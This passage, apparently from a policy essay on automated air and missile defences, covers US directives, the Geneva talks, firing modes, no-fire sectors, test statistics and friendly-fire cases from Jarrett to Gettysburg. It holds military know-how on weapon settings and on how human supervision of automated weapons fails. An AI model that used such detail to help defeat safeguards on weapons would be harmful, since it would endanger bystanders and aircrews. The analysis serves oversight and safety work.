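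The Pentagon's instructions on drones take a different direction from the Senate's draft. In autumn 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up anti-drone work, and a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A further memo, dated 5 November, required officials to record every delay or denial of a request to use anti-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote.

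As Vincent describes it, the November memo concerns approvals and does not change the rules on automatic fire. But it makes the paperwork reflect only the premise that people die when officers fail to fire. An officer who refuses permission because airliners pass overhead creates an entry that goes up to the task force. If an officer who grants permission creates no matching entry for the risk of hitting an airliner, granting it becomes safer for the officer's career, whatever the actual risks.

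### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible future agreement. Paragraph 25 of the group's report, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target without an operator stepping in, and doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

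This description contains no exception for defensive weapons. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". It had also made clear that a lethal weapon stayed within the description even if it could be used merely to destroy objects. Because the newer description refers to loss of life, the owner of an interceptor could argue that it isn't covered, since destroying a missile kills nobody. The word "capable" weakens that argument. A naval gun that shoots down missiles can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so it is capable of a lethal engagement even if it never performs one. Trophy is a less certain case, because its targets are always munitions and only its stray slugs can kill.

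A defence that fits the description would not automatically be unlawful. At the September session Switzerland referred to the "two-tier approach", which prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest. Under the December 2025 draft, regulation might include limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, a defined perimeter, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Most split-second defences already work under similar limits. The cap on engagements would cause difficulty in a saturation attack, where the attacker tries to send more drones or missiles than the defence can engage. A gun that reached its cap would have to stop for permission while more were still approaching.

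The ICRC accepted the expert group's text as a basis for treaty negotiations but asked for two additions. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people, and to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts had included the second restriction. Neither proposal mentions defensive weapons, but together they would keep missile interception lawful in principle and prohibit weapons that fire at people, without anyone having to decide what counts as defence.

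Governments have shown little interest in a special exception. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records the first reactions to the nearly final text. Switzerland, Australia, South Korea, Portugal, Austria, Japan, Brazil, Britain, Armenia and France spoke, mostly to support the text as a compromise, and none mentioned defensive systems. They may assume that existing defences are acceptable, or they may have wanted to avoid reopening a definition that had taken three years.

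More than 70 states supported the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but this was not enough because a single state can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to begin negotiating rules at the convention's review conference in November. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that activists also blamed the United States. The talks are therefore unlikely to produce a binding definition of a defensive weapon soon, so which weapons count as defensive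 will depend on national policies such as the American one.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a crewed aircraft dives at a ship that has its gun in automatic mode. The 2012 directive bars the gun from selecting humans as targets. A lawyer for the navy would say that it selects an aircraft, and the ICRC's proposals suggest the same reading, since their examples of acceptable targets include tanks and warships, which have crews. But the argument for a separate category relied on nobody being inside the target. Unlike a missile, a pilot can also turn away, lose control of a damaged aircraft or try to surrender.

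There is also often more time to respond to a crewed aircraft. If the aircraft flies at 250 m/s, the radar detects it at 20 km and the ship must stop it at 1 km, the flight between those points takes 76 s. If the machine needs 5 s, a person has 71 s, which is ample time to consider whether to approve firing. The better rule would make the gun wait for a person's approval when a track looks like a crewed aircraft, and let it fire without approval only if the time left shrinks to a few seconds. An aircraft that appears from behind a headland at close range would still be a terrible case, however the rule was worded.

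*An unidentified drone over a city building* is a less dramatic but probably far more common case. Vincent reports a surge of unauthorised drones over US bases and other sensitive sites. Even if the building counts as a manned installation, the directive's clause covers only intercepting an attempted attack, and a hovering drone may be filming, lost or delivering a parcel. It may not be military by nature, and if the gun shoots it down, it lands on the street. By default, the machine should not fire on its own here. That changes in wartime if other sensors have followed the drone from an enemy launch site, or if twenty arrive in formation, because people then have grounds to treat the next object on that path as an attack before it appears.

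A long-range interceptor is hard to call "local". Suppose a battery protects a whole region against ballistic missiles flying at 2,000 m/s. If it detects a missile at 200 km and must stop it at 20 km, it has 90 s, of which the machine needs 10 s. The remaining 80 s is plenty of time for a person to judge one missile. At 4 s per decision, one operator can judge twenty, so a salvo of thirty leaves ten with no decision. The battery can therefore qualify only because of saturation, and it should return to individual approval when the raid is over. Because airliners share its airspace, its automatic mode also needs to engage only objects on steep, very fast paths that no aircraft could fly. That restriction still relies on the radar, and interference can cause false readings, as it did with Patriot's.

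A tank protected by Trophy qualifies even while it is attacking a village, because the directive's clause covers "onboard defense of manned platforms" regardless of what the platform is doing. The test applies to each shot, and Trophy fires at grenades whether the tank is advancing or retreating. Calling the system defensive does not imply approval of the tank's attack. The word carries no approval in the law of war either, which defines attacks in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence".

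The assault still matters for bystanders because the attackers chose the time and the street. They could consider beforehand who would be near the tank when it fired slugs to defend itself, and the limits on its automatic fire should reflect that. The case for automatic fire is weaker still if the attacking vehicle has no crew. The 2012 clause would not have covered such a vehicle, but the 2023 addition can. Defending it automatically in an inhabited street puts bystanders at risk to save equipment, which the argument from lost lives does not justify.

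In the last case, a tank's protection system also fires at the people who launched the rocket. Trophy already calculates the shooter's position, so an engineer would only have to pass it to a machine gun. The return shot fails nearly every condition. It is aimed at people and could also hit civilians, such as a family in the room the rocket came from. It intercepts nothing, and it is less urgent than an interception, because the first rocket is already gone and the system can also engage a second.

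Under the directive, a machine gun that fires on its own would need the senior review, even if it were added to a system already in service. The ICRC's proposal would ban it. Section 9 of Kelly's bill protects weapons designed to intercept incoming threats, and the manufacturer could claim that this covers a system combining the gun with a launcher that stops grenades. Applying the boundary to each function separately would close that gap. The launcher could then fire on its own, but the machine gun would need a person's approval to fire.

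## Control set before the attack: modes, limits and tests

*Prior control* means that people set a weapon's engagement limits and firing mode before an attack. Unlike supervision, it still works if the operator is not watching.

Human control also requires more than switching the machine on. A sergeant who starts a gun with the last crew's settings has chosen only when it starts. A fair test is whether the people who set up the gun could have listed, before the attack, the kinds of object it would and would not shoot, and whether they could have chosen differently.

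American weapons have relied on prior control for decades. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes two restrictions on weapons that find their own targets. Designers give the weapon a library of approved target types, and it does not attack anything outside the library. They also limit where and how long it may search. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and built to release a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, with nobody watching. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low because there was nothing civilian at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

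LOCAAS, a flying weapon designed to hunt hidden missile launchers over 62 square miles or more, had the same kinds of limits and did well in tests. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and length of the search. A data link to an operator would have eased that worry, but it would have added cost and a new weakness an enemy could exploit. A base's anti-rocket gun covers a far smaller area than LOCAAS did, but the air above a base is much busier than the deep sea.

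### The settings

The *mode* determines whether a person or the machine triggers the shot. In hold mode, the machine detects and tracks targets but cannot fire. In ask mode, it needs a person's approval for each shot, and in automatic mode it fires without approval. Phalanx has two modes like these last two. A crew has more control if it can choose a mode for each type of target, so that the gun fires on its own at a rocket but needs approval to fire at a drone.

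A *weapons control order* sets how sure air defence crews must be of a target's identity before they fire. A higher commander usually issues it for a whole area. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

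Armed forces wrote these orders for people, and the orders are awkward to apply to machines. Someone has to turn "identified as hostile" into a list of measurements before a computer can apply it. The self-defence exception also covers nearly everything a gun like Phalanx does, so a commander who wants the gun not to fire under weapons hold must put it in hold mode as well.

*Target criteria* are the measurements, such as speed and trajectory, that determine which objects the weapon may fire on automatically. Speed is easy to measure, but it often fails to distinguish threats from harmless aircraft. An airliner on final approach flies at about 70 m/s, while a Shahed-type drone and many light aircraft fly at about 50 m/s. Trajectory is more useful against rockets and shells. A rocket whose motor has burnt out falls along a curve that no aircraft in normal flight follows, and a computer can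 predict where it will land. The crew can therefore restrict automatic fire to objects falling towards the base.

A *no-fire sector* is a range of directions in which the gun may not shoot. Whoever sets it has to consider where rounds that miss will go, as well as where the target is. Software can enforce the sector, and on some guns a metal stop can keep the barrels from turning into it.

*Friend-or-foe signals* are coded radio queries that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The computer can block firing on an aircraft that replies. A missing reply does not show that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's code. Airliners do not reply either, because they answer civil radar queries but do not carry the military codes.

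A *time limit* ends permission for automatic fire after a set period unless someone renews it. An *automatic return* then puts the gun back into ask mode. It can also do this when something the settings depend on fails, such as the link to an airport's flight data. Ask mode is safer for passing aircraft, but switching to it midway through a rocket attack may be deadly for people on the base. A sensible design would warn the crew a few minutes before the change and delay it while rockets were still falling.

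### A base beside an airport

Suppose a base has one gun whose rounds self-destruct after 2 km. Aircraft using a nearby civil airport take off and land along a straight north-south line that passes 1 km east of the gun. Rounds fired within 60° of due east can reach that line, so the no-fire sector has to cover 120°, a third of the horizon.

At first, the crew has no particular reason to expect an attack. Then intelligence officers warn that a group may fire rockets from the hills to the west within hours. The settings might change as follows.

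| Setting | Quiet day | Warning of rocket attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets and shells | Ask | Automatic, if the object is falling towards the base |
| Drones | Ask | Ask |
| Crewed aircraft | Hold | Hold |
| Control order | Weapons hold | Weapons tight |
| Sector towards the airport | Closed | Closed until the airport confirms that flights have stopped |
| Transponder reply, military or civil | Blocks fire | Blocks fire |
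| Expiry | Review at every change of shift | Return to ask mode after 30 minutes unless an officer renews |

The quiet-day settings carry some risk. A rocket detected 4 km away and flying at 300 m/s takes less than 12 s to reach the point 500 m out where the gun must stop it. The machine needs 5 s of that, which leaves a person less than 7 s to approve the shot. If the operator has not been following the air picture, the people on the base will probably have to depend on the alarm and the shelters. The commander weighs the risk of a surprise attack, which is unlikely on such a day, against the risk to the hundreds of aircraft that pass the gun.

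Drones stay in ask mode even under warning because their speed does not distinguish them from light aircraft, and a drone in level flight has no falling curve to identify it. Having to ask is a much greater disadvantage against a swarm than against a single drone, where it matters little. If the warning were of a swarm, the commander would have to ask the airport to stop flights before allowing automatic fire, and aircraft already on approach would need time to land.

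The closed sector is the hardest setting to accept, because an attacker who works out where it is can fire rockets over the airport. The commander could reopen part of the sector by allowing only steep shots. Rounds fired at 30° or more above the horizontal would cross the flight line at least 577 m up, while an aircraft on a normal 3° approach is about 90 m up when it is 1.7 km from touchdown. Departing aircraft climb more steeply, so they would have a smaller margin, and fragments could still fall on the runway. Steep shots would help more against mortar shells, which come down from high up, than against rockets on a flat path.

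The base and the airport should agree on the modes, limits and tests months before any attack, with a lawyer and an air traffic controller present. A crew that has just received a warning should only have to choose between prepared sets of settings.

### When settings fail

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces on the coast of Kuwait fired two Silkworm missiles at the American battleship *Missouri*. One fell into the sea, and the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down the other. The American frigate *Jarrett* was two to three miles from *Missouri* with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. *Missouri* had launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that confuses a missile's radar. According to the Pentagon's later account, the gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit *Missouri*, and the account records no injuries.

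Automatic mode and chaff are both reasonable defences when missiles are in the air, but together they became dangerous with a friendly ship in the line of fire. A no-fire sector towards *Missouri* would have prevented the hits, but it would also have left *Jarrett* without its gun on that side. The sector would also have had to move to follow *Missouri*. At a distance of 4 km, a ship crossing at 10 m/s changes its bearing by more than 8° a minute, so a fixed sector set at the start of the watch would soon have stopped covering the ship.

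Phalanx had already shown the same weakness in peacetime. During an exercise in October 1989, the gun on the American ship *El Paso* hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, apparently because the wreck still met the gun's criteria for a threat. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer.

The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons lists "jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures" among the possible causes of failure. This wording treats decoys as something the enemy uses, but the chaff in 1991 came from the ship that *Jarrett* was accompanying. The list is open-ended, so it doesn't exclude friendly decoys, but a test team that followed it literally could test the gun against enemy countermeasures and never against chaff from a friendly ship.

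Settings become outdated when the surroundings change, for example when a hospital near the base opens a helipad or the airport moves an approach route. Short time limits only partly help, because a helicopter flying at 60 m/s covers 108 km in half an hour and could have been far outside the radar's view when an officer last renewed the settings. Just Security gives an example from offensive warfare, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original decision still covers them. Settings should therefore also expire after particular events, such as a new flight plan crossing the sector or the loss of the link to air traffic control.

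An enemy can deliberately make settings outdated. Suppose the base protects airliners by barring automatic fire at anything slower than 200 m/s, and the enemy starts using jet-powered drones that fly at 150 m/s. Below 10,000 feet, airliners normally keep to an indicated speed of 250 knots, but with thinner air and a tailwind this can amount to 150 m/s over the ground. No speed threshold can reliably separate the airliners from the drones, and a crew under attack could easily lower the threshold without realising that they had also allowed automatic fire at airliners.

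### What American rules require of testing

Settings are useful only if the machine stays within them, and nobody can check that during an engagement that lasts a fraction of a second. The evidence has to come from earlier tests, which the Department of Defense directive requires even for exempt defences.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required a weapon to complete its engagements within the time that commanders and operators intended. The 2023 version added a geographic area and other constraints. If the weapon cannot stay within them, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds in time and space. However, the bounds only have to match what commanders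 and operators intend, so a commander who intended to leave a gun in automatic mode for a month would comply.

The tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. The 2012 directive said such measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version says only that they will provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns a Pentagon under secretary to work out minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. That is a reasonable aim for a weapon that has to fire to save lives, but testers cannot fail a weapon without a numerical threshold.

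The directive requires operator interfaces to show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which ones the system will perform. The interface must also give clear feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For a gun like *Jarrett*'s, the status should include the current mode, the closed sectors and the minutes left before the settings expire, although the directive does not go into that much detail.

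After a software change, the 2012 version required a regression test, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that the update has not broken anything. The 2023 version lets testers choose the best available method, but they must still check that critical safety features have not got worse. They must also identify any new "operating state" and may have to retest the whole system if the ways it can move between states have changed. In particular, testers need to know whether an update allows the system to switch from hold mode to automatic mode without a person's approval.

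Defences exempt from senior review skip one useful check. Before other autonomous weapons enter development, the senior reviewers must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", such as the people on *Missouri* and *Iwo Jima*. The testing section has no such explicit requirement, although the directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers bystanders by including unacceptable collateral damage.

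Any reviewing official can request the waiver for urgent cases. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. The waiver clause does not cover the testing section.

Senator Kelly's bill, S. 4682, would add outside checks, though perhaps not for guns like Phalanx. Before the Pentagon's testing director could certify a weapon, an independent team would try to fool it by jamming its signals, feeding it false ones and cutting its communications. The director would have 18 months to publish testing standards for the AI components of such weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines perform together. Those benchmarks could provide the numbers that the directive lacks.

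The U.S. Senate text requires retesting after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". Read literally, this would include moving a gun from a desert base to one beside an airport. Retesting after such a move makes sense, but a unit can move in a day and certification may take months. A workable rule would probably have the director certify the weapon in advance for several kinds of site and require the local commander to show that the new site is one of those kinds. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Reed and Coons proposed, also sets requirements for verifying autonomous weapons and a policy of "maximizing autonomy".

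The director's office may not be able to do all this. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that fast procurement could outpace independent testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the director's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes. In an earlier report, GAO described the current role of the Pentagon's testers as "reactive". Another watchdog report in October found that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). These findings cover many programmes besides split-second defences.

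### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers run n trials and the weapon makes no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a weapon that fails once in a thousand trials will usually pass a hundred. If the chance of an error in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

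(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Thirty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 such trials, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. A single error in the trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

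Live firings are expensive, so a test programme may include only dozens. Classification tests can be much larger, because the computer can classify real air traffic with the gun unloaded. Suppose 400 aircraft a day pass the base beside the airport, or 146,000 a year. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the error rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 146 misclassified aircraft a year. To show with 95% confidence that the average is below one a year, testers would need 438,000 clean trials, or three years of traffic.

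Limits on use reduce this burden because a misclassified aircraft is in danger only if the gun is free to fire at it. If the crew used automatic mode for ten hours a year while flights continued, about 167 aircraft would pass during those hours. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the gun would misclassify one in automatic mode about every six years. The closed sector would protect most of the misclassified aircraft, unless the fault that caused the error, such as a badly aligned radar, also gave the gun the wrong direction.

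The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand flights by the same drone on the same route are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. The enemy also chooses what to send, and will look for whatever the testers left out. The limit of 3/n therefore applies to ordinary traffic, but not to attacks by an enemy who has found a weakness.

These assumptions are particularly doubtful for *learned classifiers*, programs that derive their own rules from labelled examples. If an engineer has written a rule that bars fire at anything slower than 200 m/s, testers can try speeds just above and below the threshold and infer how the rule will behave at other speeds. A learned classifier may have no such threshold. It can classify two tracks differently even when they look almost the same to a person, so good test results on summer traffic in Kuwait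 are weak evidence that it will classify migrating geese correctly in Poland.

Strictly speaking, a retrained classifier is a new one, so its count of clean trials starts again from zero. The directive rightly requires testers to confirm that such systems can be reprogrammed quickly, because a crew facing a new drone cannot wait three years. Rerunning recorded traffic through the new version recovers much of the evidence within hours. But if developers keep adjusting the classifier until it passes the same recordings, those recordings are no longer a fair test, so testers should hold some back.

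Defenders of automation can reply that nobody requires a human crew to complete 438,000 trials without an error. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and people made most of those errors. A machine should not have to be perfect to replace a person who performs worse, but both should be measured under the same conditions, and the rule of three applies to the human results too. Mistakes also tend to vary between human crews, whereas every gun with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day.

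Engineers do better to keep the most important limits out of the classifier and put them in separate, simple code that checks the direction of fire, the time limit and the predicted point of impact before any shot. Testers can try this code at each of the 360 degrees of the horizon, whereas they can never try a classifier on every possible radar track. The classifier may still misidentify an aircraft, but that error will not make the gun fire towards the runway.

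### A gun that swung the wrong way

A perfect classifier would not prevent accidents caused by a fault in the gun. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, an Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its line of fire and shot at the soldiers beside it, killing nine and wounding more than ten others. Guns of this type fire about 18 shells a second from two barrels, so the crew had almost no chance to stop it.

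An official South African inquiry blamed the accident on a mechanical failure, a small pin that had sheared in the gun's turning mechanism. The crew were reportedly using a manual mode at the time. If the inquiry was right, a machine's choice of target played no part in the accident. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, however, and writers still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its operators.

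The dispute matters because a software fault calls for regression tests and a record of the commands the computer sent, while a sheared pin calls for regular inspection and a metal stop strong enough to keep the barrels within a safe arc. The stop would have protected the soldiers in either case, which is a good argument for fitting one wherever people have to stand near an automatic gun.

S. 4682 would make such disputes easier to settle. Weapons would have to record target data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review, though only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Pentagon would also collect reports of malfunctions and near misses in a central repository modelled on civil aviation's reporting systems, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire. Such cases are likely to be much more common than accidents, and they give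 engineers a chance to find a fault before it kills anyone. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

Civil aviation shares many of its findings across airlines and borders. But the Pentagon's repository would follow the usual secrecy rules, and Congress would hear about its trends in classified briefings, so an allied army with the same model of gun might never learn that a pin had sheared on another operator's.

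## Supervision during the attack and why it fails

Engagement limits cannot cover everything that may appear in the sky, so most armed forces also have an operator watch the weapon during an attack and stop it if it is about to hit the wrong target. The operator needs time to judge the target, information that does not depend on the machine's conclusion, the competence to use that information, and a means of stopping the shot. If any of these is missing, the operator has a formal veto but cannot change what the weapon does.

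Bode and Watts similarly require that the operator be able to understand, question and stop the weapon, and also know its weaknesses. Having enough time should be a separate condition, because an operator who meets all the others on a quiet day may meet none of them with only four seconds to act.

The operator needs independent information because catching the computer's mistakes takes evidence that is right when the computer is wrong. Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If the operator caught nine of every ten mistakes, together they would fire at one friendly aircraft in 10,000. But if the screen shows only the symbol the computer has chosen, the operator will approve nearly every mistake, and the rate will stay close to one in 1,000.

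Operators also need more than a button to stop the weapon. They have to know which mode it is in, and an officer on another ship or at a headquarters who notices the mistake has to be able to reach them in time.

### Patriot in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait were watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They queried the track for a friend-or-foe reply, received none and fired. They had shot down a British Tornado jet that was beginning its descent towards its base, killing the pilot and navigator.

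The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. ARI gives a much shorter time, less than ten seconds, but the inquiry is the better authority because its board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. A minute should be enough to consider a launch before approving it, and the crew lacked information and the right training, so the accident is weak evidence that operators need more time.

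The crew's check for a friend-or-foe reply was hardly independent of Patriot's conclusion, because its computer already used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missing reply therefore misled the computer and then seemed to confirm its conclusion when the crew checked.

The crew lacked other information that might have helped. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, they had no wide picture of the air traffic around them. They had also not loaded the codes for a simpler friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure may have stopped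 that signal too.

The Ministry of Defence summary also criticises decisions made long before the crew saw the track. Engineers had written very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, covering many types from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. Army training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and put little emphasis on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. The crew followed their rules of engagement, and Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told the British parliament that no single cause was to blame.

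Commanders responded by ordering Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery's computer could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The commanders wanted to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself. Its interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

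Hawley does not say how many seconds the tactical director had. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley attributes that judgment to hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted.

Automation contributed to both shootdowns. People fired on the Tornado because a machine had misidentified it. In the F/A-18 case, the machine fired after a person unknowingly removed the last barrier to firing. The standby order had created a veto, but that veto worked only if everyone in the chain remembered what one switch would do.

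The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake of the same kind. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, but the order had effectively taken Patriot out of combat, because crews often have too little time to ask a distant headquarters for permission to shoot one down.

### What Hawley found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how operators could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who was not surprised by the shootings in Iraq. He had written a working paper on automated air defence in 1992, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot there.

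Hawley judged that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. The 1991 Gulf War had encouraged that trust, because Patriot's automatic mode seemed to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles, though critics later disputed how many it had stopped. The Army paid little attention to reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

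Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills". Crews learned to carry out procedures in the right order, which qualified them for duty but did not teach them when to doubt what the screen showed. Hawley argues that such a crew becomes brittle in the same way as the algorithm, handling familiar situations well but failing on strange ones. A poorly trained crew therefore adds almost nothing, so the weapon is in practice fully automatic.

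Automation can also make training more demanding. An operator who aims and fires by hand practises all day, while a supervisor has to understand a complicated system well enough to overrule it on the rare occasions when it is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which designers leave people the hardest cases and take away the routine work that would have prepared them. At the base beside the airport, the gun would misclassify an aircraft in automatic mode about once in six years, so many operators would finish their posting without seeing it happen.

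### Iran Air 655

A requirement for human approval would not have prevented the worst accident involving an American air defence system. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the shot, although the ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly throughout.

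The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator reported a friend-or-foe signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and from then on the crew expected an attack. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the operator had probably picked up a military aircraft still on the ground, because the equipment was querying the area around the airport instead of the moving airliner.

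As the airliner came closer, crew members called out that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but Aegis recordings showed that it was climbing. The inquiry suggested that stress and a fixation on the expected attack had led people to distort the data without knowing it. Someone raised the possibility that the aircraft was a civilian airliner, but this did not change the decision.

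The data were largely correct, though the system may have added to the confusion. Aegis and the ships' data link had changed the airliner's track number, and later analysts noted that the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate data for that aircraft instead of the airliner. The large displays also did not show at a glance whether a track was climbing.

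The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, nearly four times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. He had independent data, a trained crew and full authority to hold fire, but he was also directing a gun battle, and the people interpreting the data for him had misread it.

The Patriot crew accepted a machine's false conclusion, while the crew of *Vincennes* reached a false conclusion themselves, despite the machine's correct measurements. Requiring a person to approve each shot protects against the first kind of error only if the person has information the machine lacks, and it also makes the second kind possible. An automatic mode restricted to fast, low missiles would probably not have fired at a climbing airliner, but one set to fire at any unidentified aircraft near the ship could have killed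 the same 290 people.

Bad data can also mislead the person deciding whether to fire. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's investigation found that the crew had moved their launcher without properly realigning its radar, which was more than 100 degrees off. As a result, the airliner, which had just taken off from Tehran's airport, appeared to be approaching the city from elsewhere. The operator could not reach a superior and fired without the required permission.

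### Friendly fire since 2024

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* had one of the most modern versions of Aegis and far better sensors than *Vincennes* had decades earlier. On the night of 21 December 2024, *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea when it fired two missiles at the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land.

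The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet switched on their afterburners and saw a missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

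*Gettysburg*'s crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown" and then took them for cruise missiles of the kind that Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the strike group. Several systems that should have corrected them were not working properly:

- The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, and the operators on duty did not know that it was failing that night.
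- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The last two come from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which also reports that the friend-or-foe problem affected ships besides cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

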